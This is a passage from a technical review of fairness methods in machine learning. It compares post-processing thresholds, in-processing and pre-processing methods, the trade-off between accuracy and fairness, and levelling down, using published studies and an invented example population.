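They also used the test outcomes to calculate the best accuracy that any post-processing of the same scores could have reached. It was at most a point higher in each case, so the constraints caused the loss. A better way of adjusting the same scores would not have recovered it, though better scores might.

### What small tolerances allow

These results are in some tension with an earlier, more hopeful paper, *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). In it, Bell, Bynum and colleagues argued that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice because practitioners usually accept approximate equality. They used five datasets, on Ukrainian and Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and New York residents, to test 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, an optimisation program looked for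 a set of people to flag, at most 70% of them correctly, that kept the gaps between groups in FPR, false negative rate (FNR) and PPV within 5 points. It found one for 29 of the 32.

Base rates explain much of the variation. For commuting times in New York, the racial groups' base rates differ by up to 21 points but are fairly close to 50%, and the program found solutions that flagged between 5% and 55% of people. For a German-language exam in Ukraine, urban and rural students differ by 18 points around an overall rate of only 11%, and there was no solution, whatever share of students was flagged. In the diabetes data, women and men differ by 45 points, and there were solutions only when the program flagged between 5% and 10% of patients.

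Bell and colleagues also worked out an exact condition for a version with equal accuracy in place of equal PPV. If two groups have identical error rates, their accuracy still differs by the base-rate gap times (FPR − FNR). With a tolerance of γ on all three measures, a solution therefore exists whenever

|FPR − FNR| ≤ 2γ / base-rate gap

In the invented population, where the groups' base rates differ by 18 points, a 5-point tolerance on equal accuracy lets the FNR and FPR differ by up to 56 points, which covers about 80% of their possible combinations. Equal accuracy is a much weaker requirement than equal predictive values. After the equalised-odds correction, the invented classifier has an FNR of 45.9% and an FPR of 13.5%, a difference well within that limit, but its PPV still differs by 15 points between the groups.

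The main experiment does use PPV, but its program chose whom to flag by looking at the true outcomes, which is a more serious problem. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, so does a model that selects it, since a function could map each person's row number to a decision. Such a function would be useless for new applicants. Jiang and Dobriban object to the inference from a set to a model, and Bell and colleagues leave open how anyone would find a usable model.

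The other difficulty is that Bell and colleagues' three criteria omit the false omission rate (FOR), the measure to which the violation moved in the experiments on COMPAS and ACSIncome. The identity shows that the violation must appear in at least one of the four measures. On ProPublica's counts, four gaps of 5 points each add up to at most 0.024 after weighting, but the COMPAS labels have a net total of 0.026. A classifier with that Brier score or a worse one therefore cannot keep all four gaps within 5 points. Bell and colleagues are right that tolerance and better predictions both make more combinations attainable, but three measures can be within tolerance while the fourth has a large gap.

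### A child-welfare classifier in Oregon

An organisation that equalises error rates with modest adjustments may lose almost no accuracy but still move the unfairness to calibration. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a tool they built at Oregon's Department of Human Services. It predicts whether a child who returns home from state care will re-enter care within a year, as 17% did, and uses three thresholds to sort cases into four tiers of risk. A work group of staff, current and former foster youth, foster parents and others chose equalised odds as the fairness criterion. The group rejected randomised decisions, so the correction set separate thresholds for each of four racial and ethnic groups and equalised error rates only approximately.

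At the middle threshold, the correction lowered the false positive rate from 34.0% to 29.4% for black children and raised it from 20.6% to 25.2% for a group that combined Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children. Between the two most mismatched groups, the ratio of the lower error rate to the higher was 0.61 before the correction and 0.82 after it. The correction changed fewer than 5% of the risk scores and reduced accuracy by at most one point.

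Calibration and predictive parity both got worse, which Purdy and Glass call an unavoidable consequence of the impossibility theorems. They show the size of the changes only in charts, but their other figures allow a partial estimate. These imply that about 20% of black children and 14% of the combined group returned to care. At the middle threshold, PPV would then have been about 32% for both groups before the correction, and about 34% for black children and 30% for the combined group after it. This 4-point gap is small compared with the 13-point gap in false positive rates, which the correction reduced to 4 points.

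The tool was not well calibrated to begin with. In its lowest tier, one group's failure rate was only about half another's. When Purdy and Glass ran the same procedure with calibration as the target, the worst ratio of failure rates in that tier rose from 0.53 to 0.71. They tuned the thresholds and measured the results on the same cases, and they acknowledge that this may make the procedure look better than it is.

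### Measuring calibration on the scores

Two studies from 2026 report calibration alongside error measures, and in both it matters what the researchers calibrated. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* examines classifiers that tend to rate harmless comments as toxic when they mention a group such as black people. The study compared ordinary training with reweighting and Group DRO, which trains hardest on whichever group currently has the largest error. Both alternatives reduced the problem for all eight identities studied, but they produced classifiers that were worse at ranking toxic comments about a group above harmless comments about other things. Overall, the chance that a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one fell from 94.0% to about 92.7%.

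Reweighting roughly tripled the difference in calibration error between comments that mention a group and other comments, to about 0.23 for mentions of black or white people. Group DRO removed the difference by making the scores badly calibrated for all comments, with an overall calibration error ten times as high as before. It would have ranked best of the three on calibration gaps alone.

*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models on generated data, compared patients by type of insurance. In six runs on two diseases, adjusting the decision thresholds narrowed the error-rate gap every time, while Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcome rates, improved calibration in only four. A larger set of 48 runs on 16 diseases showed a similar pattern. But adjusting a threshold changes decisions without changing scores, so the calibration error of the scores could not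 have revealed any harm from it. The audit would have had to compare PPV and FOR between the insurance groups to show how the new thresholds affected the meaning of a flag.

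## Experiments that compare methods by their accuracy cost

Papers that propose a fairness method usually compare its accuracy and the gap it leaves between groups with those of older methods. The comparison often includes the post-processing method that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, which gives each group its own threshold. Many later papers reported improvements on it, and Cruz and Hardt tested whether those improvements were real. Hardt has a stake in the answer because he helped create the original method, but he and Cruz published their code and the results for every model they trained.

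### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt found two common errors in the earlier papers. The first is comparing methods with different amounts of slack. Post-processing usually enforces exact equality of error rates, while most pre-processing and in-processing methods leave a small gap, and a looser requirement reduces accuracy less. The second is comparing methods with different underlying models. A new method may look better only because it uses a better predictor.

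In the invented population, exact equalised odds gave an accuracy of 73.2%. Suppose a new method reaches 76% but leaves gaps of up to 5 points between groups. Group thresholds with the same 5-point allowance reach 74.8%, so 1.6 points of the new method's 2.8-point advantage come from the allowance. The other 1.2 points could come from better scores.

Cruz and Hardt correct for slack by comparing methods at the same allowed gap. They correct for different underlying models with a procedure they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the most correct decisions. The result is the most accurate unconstrained classifier that the model's scores allow, which they can compare with other unconstrained classifiers. They can also apply post-processing to the same scores and compare the result with the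 original fair model.

Suppose a fairness method raises everyone's score in Group B of the invented population, so that the low scorers go from 0.2 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all of Group B, and accuracy falls to 56%. Unprocessing raises Group B's threshold above 0.55 and brings accuracy back to the original 80%, because the low scorers still score below the high scorers. If a method instead gave everyone in Group A the same score, no threshold could separate them, and unprocessing would bring accuracy back to only 65%.

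Unprocessing barely changes models that had no fairness constraint. Ordinary training tends to produce scores calibrated within each group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that the best threshold for such scores is the same in every group. That threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative, or 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad.

### Eleven thousand models

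Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment), each with between 0.6 million and 2.3 million people. They also used a survey of medical care with 49,075 records. They ran each of the five tasks twice, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only white and black people, which makes 11 scenarios with the medical survey.

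They trained four standard models (logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting) and combined them with five fairness methods. Two were pre-processing methods, one that re-encodes people's data to hide their group and one that removes correlations between the inputs and the group. The other three were exponentiated gradient, its grid-search version, and a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. Some methods work only with certain models, so there were 20 pairings, including the four models with no fairness method. They trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each pairing, or 1,000 per scenario.

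In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then calculated the best group thresholds for that model at every allowed gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared its results with those of all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

The single model with group thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, in all 11 scenarios. "Matched" means within a 95% confidence interval, so other methods may still have small advantages. But the test was demanding, because it compared one model chosen in advance with the best of a thousand, which was partly selected by luck.

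The pre-processing methods did poorly, and the one that re-encodes people's data reached small gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and the constrained gradient boosting did best. Exponentiated gradient took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the plain model, while calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method. The method had helped by producing better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain this, and they mention other research in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy data. Fairness methods can therefore be useful during training, but Cruz and Hardt's result means that any benefit is available through the scores, and that group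 thresholds can then set the trade-off.

### Why thresholds are hard to beat

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that post-processing is close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Suppose a score is exactly the probability of the outcome given everything recorded about a person, including their group, and another classifier flags 30% of the people in one group who have a score of 0.6. On average, 60% of those it flags will have the outcome, whichever people it picks, because the score already accounts for everything recorded about them. Picking the 30% at random would give the same expected numbers of true and false positives.

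The same substitution works for every score in every group. The resulting rule uses only the score and the group, and has the same accuracy and error rates as the other classifier. Post-processing looks for the best rule of this kind, so no other classifier can beat it.

Post-processing is not necessarily optimal if the scores are poor. If a model ignores a useful input, people with the same score differ in ways that another classifier could use. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing is not optimal, for particular models and ways of measuring loss. Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their experiments. They think this is because methods such as gradient boosting come close to the true probabilities on tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns). They did not test images or text, and they acknowledge that scores may be further from optimal on small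 datasets. Their results on the medical survey had wide confidence intervals.

These experiments also measured fairness only by gaps in error rates. The substitution argument covers predictive values too, since they come from the same counts, but the experiments did not record them. In the invented population, group thresholds with a 10-point allowance reach 76.3% accuracy, which would look good in this kind of comparison, but they widen the gap in false omission rate (FOR) from zero under the original classifier to 12 points.

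Thresholds also require knowing the person's group for each decision. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, note that it is unclear whether models can legally use such data. An organisation that cannot use it must use another method, even if thresholds would be more accurate.

### Other comparisons of the same methods

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) had supported the same conclusion before Cruz and Hardt. It compared separate thresholds for each group with removing the group attribute from the data, six ways of resampling the data, and training with a constraint on error rates. Across four real policy problems, group thresholds consistently removed the disparities, while the other methods gave inconsistent results. Unlike Cruz and Hardt, the study tested a use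 in which an agency picks a fixed number of people to help.

Two papers from 2026 also support thresholds. On the Adult census data, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compared the best decision rules for a set of estimated probabilities with an in-processing method that did not use the group. The best rules clearly performed better. The in-processing method had still, in effect, learnt separate thresholds for the two groups from the other inputs. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic data with noise added to protect people's privacy. Post-processing reduced the disparities most. Among the post-processing methods, the reject-option rule and equalised odds were the most reliable, and calibrated equalised odds was the most variable.

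*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) found that no post-processing method consistently performed best across three datasets. This is consistent with Cruz and Hardt, because methods that approach the same optimum should perform about equally well.

### When a standard toolkit makes disparities worse

Thresholds that work well in theory can still fail when fitted to limited data. Narla, whose results on selection rates appeared earlier, used ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for group thresholds. The study has eight evaluations from seven independent sources, because two use the same law school data. Each evaluation uses two or three standard models, for a total of 21 pairs of model and dataset.

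Of the 14 pairs with large initial gaps in selection rates, 9 were successes. Counting the law school data only once changes this to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. Two checks reversed all five failures. The first left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a group of one can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%. The tool calculates the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest rates, so that one person could determine it.

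The second check used thresholds chosen on data held out from training. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so thresholds that look right on those data work badly for new people. The table shows the gap in selection rates, in percentage points, for each of the five failures.

| Data and model | As first measured | Check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | groups of 30 or more | 38.5 → 18.7 |
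| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | groups of 30 or more | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | groups of 30 or more | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | groups of 30 or more | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | thresholds from unseen data | 23.5 → 0.7 |

Leaving out small groups makes the measurement steadier, but the tool's effect on people in those groups, such as the seven Asian defendants, remains unknown.

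The evidence that thresholds harm classifiers that are already nearly fair is much weaker. It consists of four pairs from two lending datasets. Three of the four failed, but coin tosses would produce at least three failures nearly a third of the time. In those three, the gap in selection rates rose by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. A gap that starts near zero has little room to fall, and thresholds fitted to one sample will never match another perfectly. The largest rise, from 7 to 18 points, was in the gap for gradient boosting on agricultural loans when Narla required equal error rates instead.

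Narla's accuracy losses are hard to interpret because the comparison changed the objective and added a fairness constraint at the same time. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy on the law school data, and models lost between 7 and 13 points on the medical data. The original models used the default threshold, while Narla set the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured how much the change of objective can matter. Thresholds fitted for balanced accuracy appeared to lower the worst-off group's ordinary accuracy by 13.3 points, but its balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points.

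The change of objective can also produce equality that few people would want. On data from the lender Lending Club, gradient boosting without the intervention predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. After the intervention the ratio was almost exactly 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers default, so at least half of the people it flagged would have repaid.

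### Language models on the same task

Some researchers have recently used large language models for these predictions. They write a person's record as a sentence, show the model labelled examples, and ask for a prediction. To make the predictions fairer, they change which examples the model sees. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such methods with eight conventional ones on the Adult, COMPAS and Credit datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the main language model.

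The conventional methods were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons and predicted significantly better in 20 of 24. On average, their gap in selection rates was about half as large and their accuracy was 11% higher. Fine-tuning the language model on the full training data narrowed the difference, but fine-tuned models were never significantly fairer than the conventional methods and predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

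Earlier papers reported better results for language models because they tested them on data balanced to have equal numbers from each group and outcome. When Li and colleagues used the data's natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

The study also tested four stronger models on Adult, including GPT-5, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. These comparisons used averages across prompting methods, including some very weak ones, such as one that deliberately gives the model examples with wrong labels. With examples chosen by a search for fairness and accuracy, GPT-5 was right 82.7% of the time, and its average gap in error rates between men and women was 6.6 points. The conventional methods averaged 83.4% and 6.8 points. Picking a good prompting method after seeing the results favors GPT-5, but including the weak ones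 in the averages makes the difference look larger than it has to be. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the study doesn't show how current language models compare.

The conventional results also show how the slack error can arise. For men and women in COMPAS, equalised-odds post-processing reduced the average error-rate gap from 26 points to 3, but accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.9%. Correlation tuning, a pre-processing method, left a 5-point gap with 65.1% accuracy. The apparent disadvantage of post-processing here came from the equalised-odds version. The reject-option rule, another post-processing method, which in effect moves the group thresholds, also left a 5-point gap, with 64.7% accuracy.

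### Claims that fairness costs nothing

Several papers report that fairness need not reduce accuracy. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) trained neural networks on COMPAS, Adult, bank marketing data and health records. Their baseline was the most accurate of 96 networks with different settings. For each of two in-processing methods, they trained 960 networks, combining the same 96 settings with ten strengths of the fairness term. From these they chose the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the baseline on validation data.

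With adversarial training, the racial gap in selection rates on COMPAS fell from 14.5 points to 2.6, while accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.4%. On Adult, the gap between men and women fell from 18.4 points to 14.9, and accuracy rose from 85.4% to 85.6%. The accuracy gains amount to about 9 more correct predictions on the COMPAS test data and 33 on Adult's, so they could easily be chance, but they are reasonable evidence that accuracy did not fall much.

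Islam and colleagues give two explanations. A fairness term can keep a model from fitting quirks of its training data, so it predicts better for new people. This may be why the gains were larger on COMPAS, where the networks overfitted most. Alternatively, many models may be about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people, so an organisation can choose the model that spreads its mistakes most evenly.

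The search may also explain part of the result, because the fair methods had ten times as many attempts as the baseline. An ordinary model with 960 attempts might have been more accurate too, although nothing in its design would have made it fairer. When Islam and colleagues kept the baseline's settings and varied only the strength of the fairness term, no model on Adult or the bank data was both fairer and at least as accurate on validation data. They accept that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy generally holds when someone requires a high degree of fairness.

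*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers four cases in which agencies can help only a limited number of people. A county in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region, out of about 300,000, who were most likely to drop out. The other two cases were safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose and help for school projects that were unlikely to find funding.

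The original models selected people in need from different groups at very unequal rates. In the Kansas case, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people. Rodolfa and colleagues used a separate threshold for each group to equalise these rates while keeping the number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to. The disparities mostly disappeared, and the share of places that went to people with the outcome never changed by more than one percentage point.

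The claim for predictive parity is narrower. Hsu and colleagues tested about 400 variations on ten datasets and measured calibration error in the group with the worst calibration. When group data was unavailable at every stage, tuning a gradient boosting model for accuracy was the best method more often than any other, but on only three of the ten datasets. General calibration methods did little better, probably because they mostly help the largest group. When group data was available, including the group as an input was usually the best method, and accuracy varied little between methods. These results don't apply to error rates, which Hsu and colleagues' measure doesn't include.

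### When both sides are right

These findings are compatible with Cruz and Hardt's, because the loss of accuracy depends on where the classifier starts, how much equality is required and how many people the classifier selects.

If the original model is less accurate than the data allow, a better one can improve both accuracy and fairness. Islam and colleagues probably found some gains of this kind, and so did Cruz and Hardt when a fairness method produced the best scores. These gains end once the model reaches the accuracy-fairness frontier.

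The tolerance, or how much unfairness a method may leave, matters as much. In the invented population, a 30-point tolerance did not reduce accuracy, while exact equality reduced it by 6.8 points. Kim and colleagues define a solution by both the unfairness it may leave and the performance it may lose. A claim that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy means little without the tolerance. For white and black people in Cruz and Hardt's data on employment and moving house, the best unconstrained model had error-rate gaps below one point, so any method could have achieved equality there with almost no loss of accuracy.

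Limited places reduce the loss of accuracy for a different reason. Suppose an agency has 40 places for people in the invented population with a score of 0.8, of whom 50 are in Group A and 20 in Group B. If it chooses among them at random, it reaches 46% of the people with the outcome in Group A and 29% in Group B. If it reserves about 24 places for Group A and 16 for Group B, it reaches 39% in each group. Either way, 80% of the places go to people with the outcome, so equalizing the percentages does not reduce accuracy.

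With 70 places, the agency can take all the high scorers, and 80% of the places again go to people with the outcome. But to equalise the true positive rates, it must now replace about 13 high scorers in Group A with low scorers from Group B, and the share falls to 68%. Rodolfa and colleagues expected the loss of accuracy to grow when resources are less limited, or when the data predict outcomes much less accurately for one group. In the Kansas case, they saw no such increase at any number of places they tried.

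Even with 40 places, reserving places to make the groups equal in one respect widens the FOR gap from 12 points to 17, because it leaves more people with the outcome unhelped in Group A and fewer in Group B. The agency still helps 32 people with the outcome and 8 without it, so by Elzayn and Goldin's identity the net total unfairness of its decisions is unchanged.

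## Which people gain and which lose

A smaller gap between two groups does not show which group's rate changed. In the invented population, an organisation can close the 30-point gap in true positive rates by withholding flags from some of Group A's high scorers, as in the earlier equal-opportunity solution, or by keeping every existing flag and also flagging six in ten of Group B's low scorers.

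| | Original | Fewer flags in Group A | More flags in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Group A | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| True positive rate, Group B | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| People flagged who have the outcome | 56 | 41 | 65.6 |
| People flagged who do not | 14 | 10.3 | 52.4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Net total unfairness | 0.0298 | 0.0353 | 0.0393 |

Suppose people who are flagged get a place on a treatment programme. The first method takes places from 15 people in Group A who need them and gives Group B nothing, which is levelling down. The second gives places to about 10 more people in Group B who need them, and to 38 more who don't. Only the second method helps anybody, but Elzayn and Goldin's total is higher for it because it makes more errors. Their total depends on prediction error, so it doesn't show whether a gap closed because one group lost or because the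 other gained.

### Eight methods on five datasets

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, recorded what happened to each group separately. They applied eight fairness methods to 44 tasks from five datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and data on healthcare needs) and four standard models, and ran each method 20 times on each task. Thirty-two of the tasks have two groups, a privileged one that tends to get better outcomes in the data and an unprivileged one. Applying the eight methods to these 32 tasks gives 256 combinations. A positive decision in this study is always the favourable one, such as a label of good credit or low risk of reoffending.

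The privileged group's selection rate (the share of its members who received favourable decisions) fell significantly in 133 of the 256 combinations and rose in 19. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 164 and fell in 8. True positive rates followed the same pattern. The table gives averages over the 32 tasks for three methods described earlier, with the privileged group's rate first in each cell.

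| Method | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48.9% / 34.8% | 70.4% / 60.5% | 33.4% / 22.9% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% / 38.5% | 64.6% / 66.1% | 29.1% / 26.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% / 35.4% | 65.4% / 64.9% | 33.4% / 23.5% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 46.5% / 39.2% | 66.0% / 63.1% | 32.3% / 28.7% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, in contrast to levelling down, but the published counts don't quite establish that. In 92 combinations the unprivileged group's selection rate did not rise significantly. If the privileged group's rate fell in any of those, that would be levelling down, and the published counts don't show how often this happened.

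Who gains and who loses also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues reported selection rates and error rates by group, but accuracy only for everyone together. In the invented population, the equalised-odds correction flags fewer people in Group A and more in Group B, which transfers favourable decisions from one group to the other. But it also lowers accuracy in both groups, so both lose by that measure.

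The other 12 tasks had two protected attributes and so four groups. The least privileged group's selection rate rose in 57 of 84 combinations, and the most privileged group's fell in 41. The second most privileged group's rate rose about as often as it fell, with 23 rises and 25 falls.

### When a false positive is a benefit

The unprivileged group's false positive rate rose significantly in 156 of the 256 combinations. Chen and colleagues argue that this increase, unlike most increases in error rates, can be a benefit, because a false positive here is a favourable decision for someone who did not qualify for it.

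Whether a false positive benefits the person who receives it varies across the datasets. In COMPAS, a false positive is a person who will reoffend but gets a low-risk label, which benefits the defendant but may harm a future victim. In German Credit, it is a loan to someone who will not repay, which can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal. In Bank Marketing, it is a sales call to a customer who does not want the account. The label in Adult records only whether someone earned more than $50,000, so no decision follows from the prediction. The total of 156 increases across these tasks is therefore a poor measure of how many people were better off.

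The medical case is the clearest because a wrong decision in either direction can harm the patient. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for about 18,000 people in an American health survey. They used a 1.5% risk threshold from earlier research, above which a patient can expect screening to do more good than harm. Applying that threshold to everyone would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

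Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would have a test that isn't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test they should have. No patient's screening decision would improve. This conclusion depends on 1.5% being the right threshold for every patient. If late diagnosis does more damage in one group, for instance because its members have worse access to treatment, different thresholds could be justified on medical grounds.

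Leaving race out of the model, another common intervention, causes similar errors. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model without race would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients without a screening that would benefit them and send about 9% of white patients for a screening they would be better off without.

### Changing decisions for one group only

Chen and colleagues then tried to help the unprivileged group without making the privileged group worse off. They kept the original predictions for the privileged group and used MirrorFair, the method that had raised the unprivileged group's rates most often, only for the unprivileged group. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on an altered copy, then combines their predictions.

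The privileged group's selection rate was significantly higher in 19 of the 32 tasks and lower in one than when MirrorFair was used for everyone. The unprivileged group's results and overall accuracy hardly differed, but the gap in selection rates was significantly wider in 16 tasks and narrower in one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against the fairness measures, because the measures can get worse when one group does better and nobody does worse.

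They are right about the measures, but the one-group version also raised the overall selection rate more, by 3.3 percentage points on average compared with 2.3 for the full version. A court can label any number of people low-risk, but a lender with a fixed budget cannot approve more loans without refusing someone else. Precision, the share of decisions for each class that are correct, was also significantly lower in 6 tasks and never higher. Whoever bears the consequences of wrong decisions therefore loses too, and the comparison between the two groups leaves that party out.

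A cruder rule, which lowered the unprivileged group's threshold until its selection rate matched the privileged group's, was significantly less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks. The same problem is larger in the invented population, where raising Group B's true positive rate to Group A's takes 48 extra flags, four-fifths of them wrong.

### Levelling down in images and text

Earlier work on images and text had found levelling down. According to Chen and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues reported in 2022 that fairness methods for image models reduced performance for every group, and most for the privileged one. Maheshwari and colleagues reported in 2023 that, with several protected attributes, methods for images and text harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

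Zietlow and colleagues' explanation is that large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly. A model that makes no errors on its training images has equal error rates across groups on those images, so a constraint on those error rates has nothing to correct, and the gap appears only on new images. The eight methods on tabular data left an average training error of 9%, and each group's selection rate moved in the same direction on the training data as on the test data. These results fit the explanation, although Chen and colleagues did not test it by varying the size of their models.

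Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven image datasets, which include photographs of faces and of skin lesions. (LVLMs are large models that take both images and text. The larger ones were more accurate but not consistently fairer.) They first tuned an ordinary model carefully, and it often matched the fairness methods. They then checked how each method changed the results for the better-predicted and the worse-predicted group. Adding up their test results gives:

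| Change from the tuned ordinary model | Results |
|---|---|
| Both groups better | 29 |
| Worse-predicted group better, other group worse | 9 |
| Both groups worse | 39 |
| Better-predicted group better, other group worse | 13 |

The most common result is a loss for both groups, even though Tan and colleagues picked a version of each method that helped both groups on validation data whenever one existed. Many of the differences are small, so some of the 90 results may be due more to chance than to the method.

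One of the larger losses came on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, where the model had to rank malignant lesions above benign ones and the groups were younger and older patients. GapReg, which adds a penalty for differences between groups during training, narrowed the gap in ranking scores from 4.1 points to 3.1. It lowered the score for the better-predicted age group from 88.8 to 85.6 and for the other from 84.7 to 82.6. A hospital that tracked only the gap would miss that the model had become worse for both groups.

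Levelling down also happens on tabular data. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine interventions, alone and in combinations of two or three, with logistic regression on four benchmark datasets. On the Adult census data, 13 of the interventions and combinations narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women. Only three of the 13 lowered the rate for both. Five lowered it for women and raised it for men. The other five raised it for at least one group and did not lower it for women.

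In tests by Ghai and colleagues, combining interventions hurt the groups they were meant to help. With three interventions instead of none, the average F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, fell from 69% to 61% for privileged groups and from 63% to 49% for unprivileged ones. The tests used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might have prevented some of the decline.

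### The objection to levelling down, and some replies

The new skin-lesion model made predictions worse for both groups. If it missed a cancer in a patient from the better-predicted group, the hospital could not say that the missed diagnosis had helped a patient in the other group. Anyone who still considers the model an improvement must think that equality is worth having even when it benefits nobody. Chen and colleagues cite Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The unfairness of fair machine learning* (2023), among the critics who call this approach "strictly egalitarian", because it compares groups with each other and ignores how well each of them does.

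Ghai and colleagues describe a view on which such losses are acceptable. If past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes, lower accuracy on those records is not necessarily a real loss, and equal representation can take priority over it. This is a good argument where the records are unreliable, as in the earlier example of doctors who missed half of one group's cases, where the constraint improved true accuracy. But it depends on the loss not being real, so it does not help where the outcome is well established, as with a laboratory result.

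A better reply is that barring a company from selling a diagnostic tool until it works equally well for both groups gives the company a reason to collect better data on the group it serves badly. The rule would then do good over time, even though it causes some levelling down. This works only if the company can improve its predictions for the badly served group and finds that cheaper than making its predictions worse for the other group. Meanwhile, the harm falls on patients, who can do nothing about the data.

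Some apparent cases of levelling down, in which an intervention harms some people and benefits nobody, turn out to be transfers when places are limited. If a clinic has 40 places and selects fewer people from one group, it can offer the freed places to the other group. The question is then whether the transfer is fair. The levelling-down objection is strongest for things that one person can have without depriving another, such as an accurate diagnosis.

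The gap between groups can also widen when both groups gain. Tan and colleagues classify RandAugment, which alters training images at random and has no fairness goal, as improving results for both groups on all seven datasets. But the gap between the groups' accuracy or ranking scores widened on five of the seven, because the better-predicted group gained more. Tan and colleagues count this as a success, since they require that no group end up worse off than under the ordinary model. Judged by the gap alone, RandAugment would be a failure on those five datasets. Reporting each group's results before and after the intervention would let readers apply their own standard.

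### Groups that the constraint leaves out

A fairness intervention protects only the groups specified in it. Chen et al. (2024) found that reducing bias on one protected attribute can increase it on others.

In the invented population, correcting for group can create a gap between the sexes. Suppose 41 of the 82 people with the outcome are women and 41 are men, and the original classifier finds 28 of each, so there is no gap at first. Group A contains 24 of those 28 women and 16 of the 28 men. In Group B, the classifier misses 16 people with the outcome, 9 women and 7 men. The equalised-odds correction withholds flags from Group A's high scorers, and most of those with the outcome are women. After the correction, the classifier finds 51% of the women with the outcome and 57% of the men.

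The net total for Groups A and B doesn't depend on how men and women are distributed between them, so it doesn't reflect this new gap. An organisation could calculate separate totals for sex and age, but it would have to know which attributes to check. Applying fairness constraints to every combination of attributes is harder because the groups become small and numerous.

### Inequality within a group

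Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measured unfairness between individuals with an index that economists use for income inequality. They give each person a benefit b, which is 2 for an undeserved favourable decision, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one. The index is

I = ½ × [mean of b² / (mean of b)² − 1]

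and it is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It splits exactly into a part between groups, calculated as if every member had the group's average benefit, and a part within groups.

If a flag is the favourable decision, the original invented classifier has an inequality index of 0.111, of which only 0.002 is between Groups A and B. After the equalised-odds correction, the index calculated from expected counts is 0.161, and the part between groups is still about 0.002. The correction increased inequality within groups by taking flags at random from some of Group A's high scorers. If a flag is unfavourable, such as detention, the index also rises, from 0.087 to 0.104.

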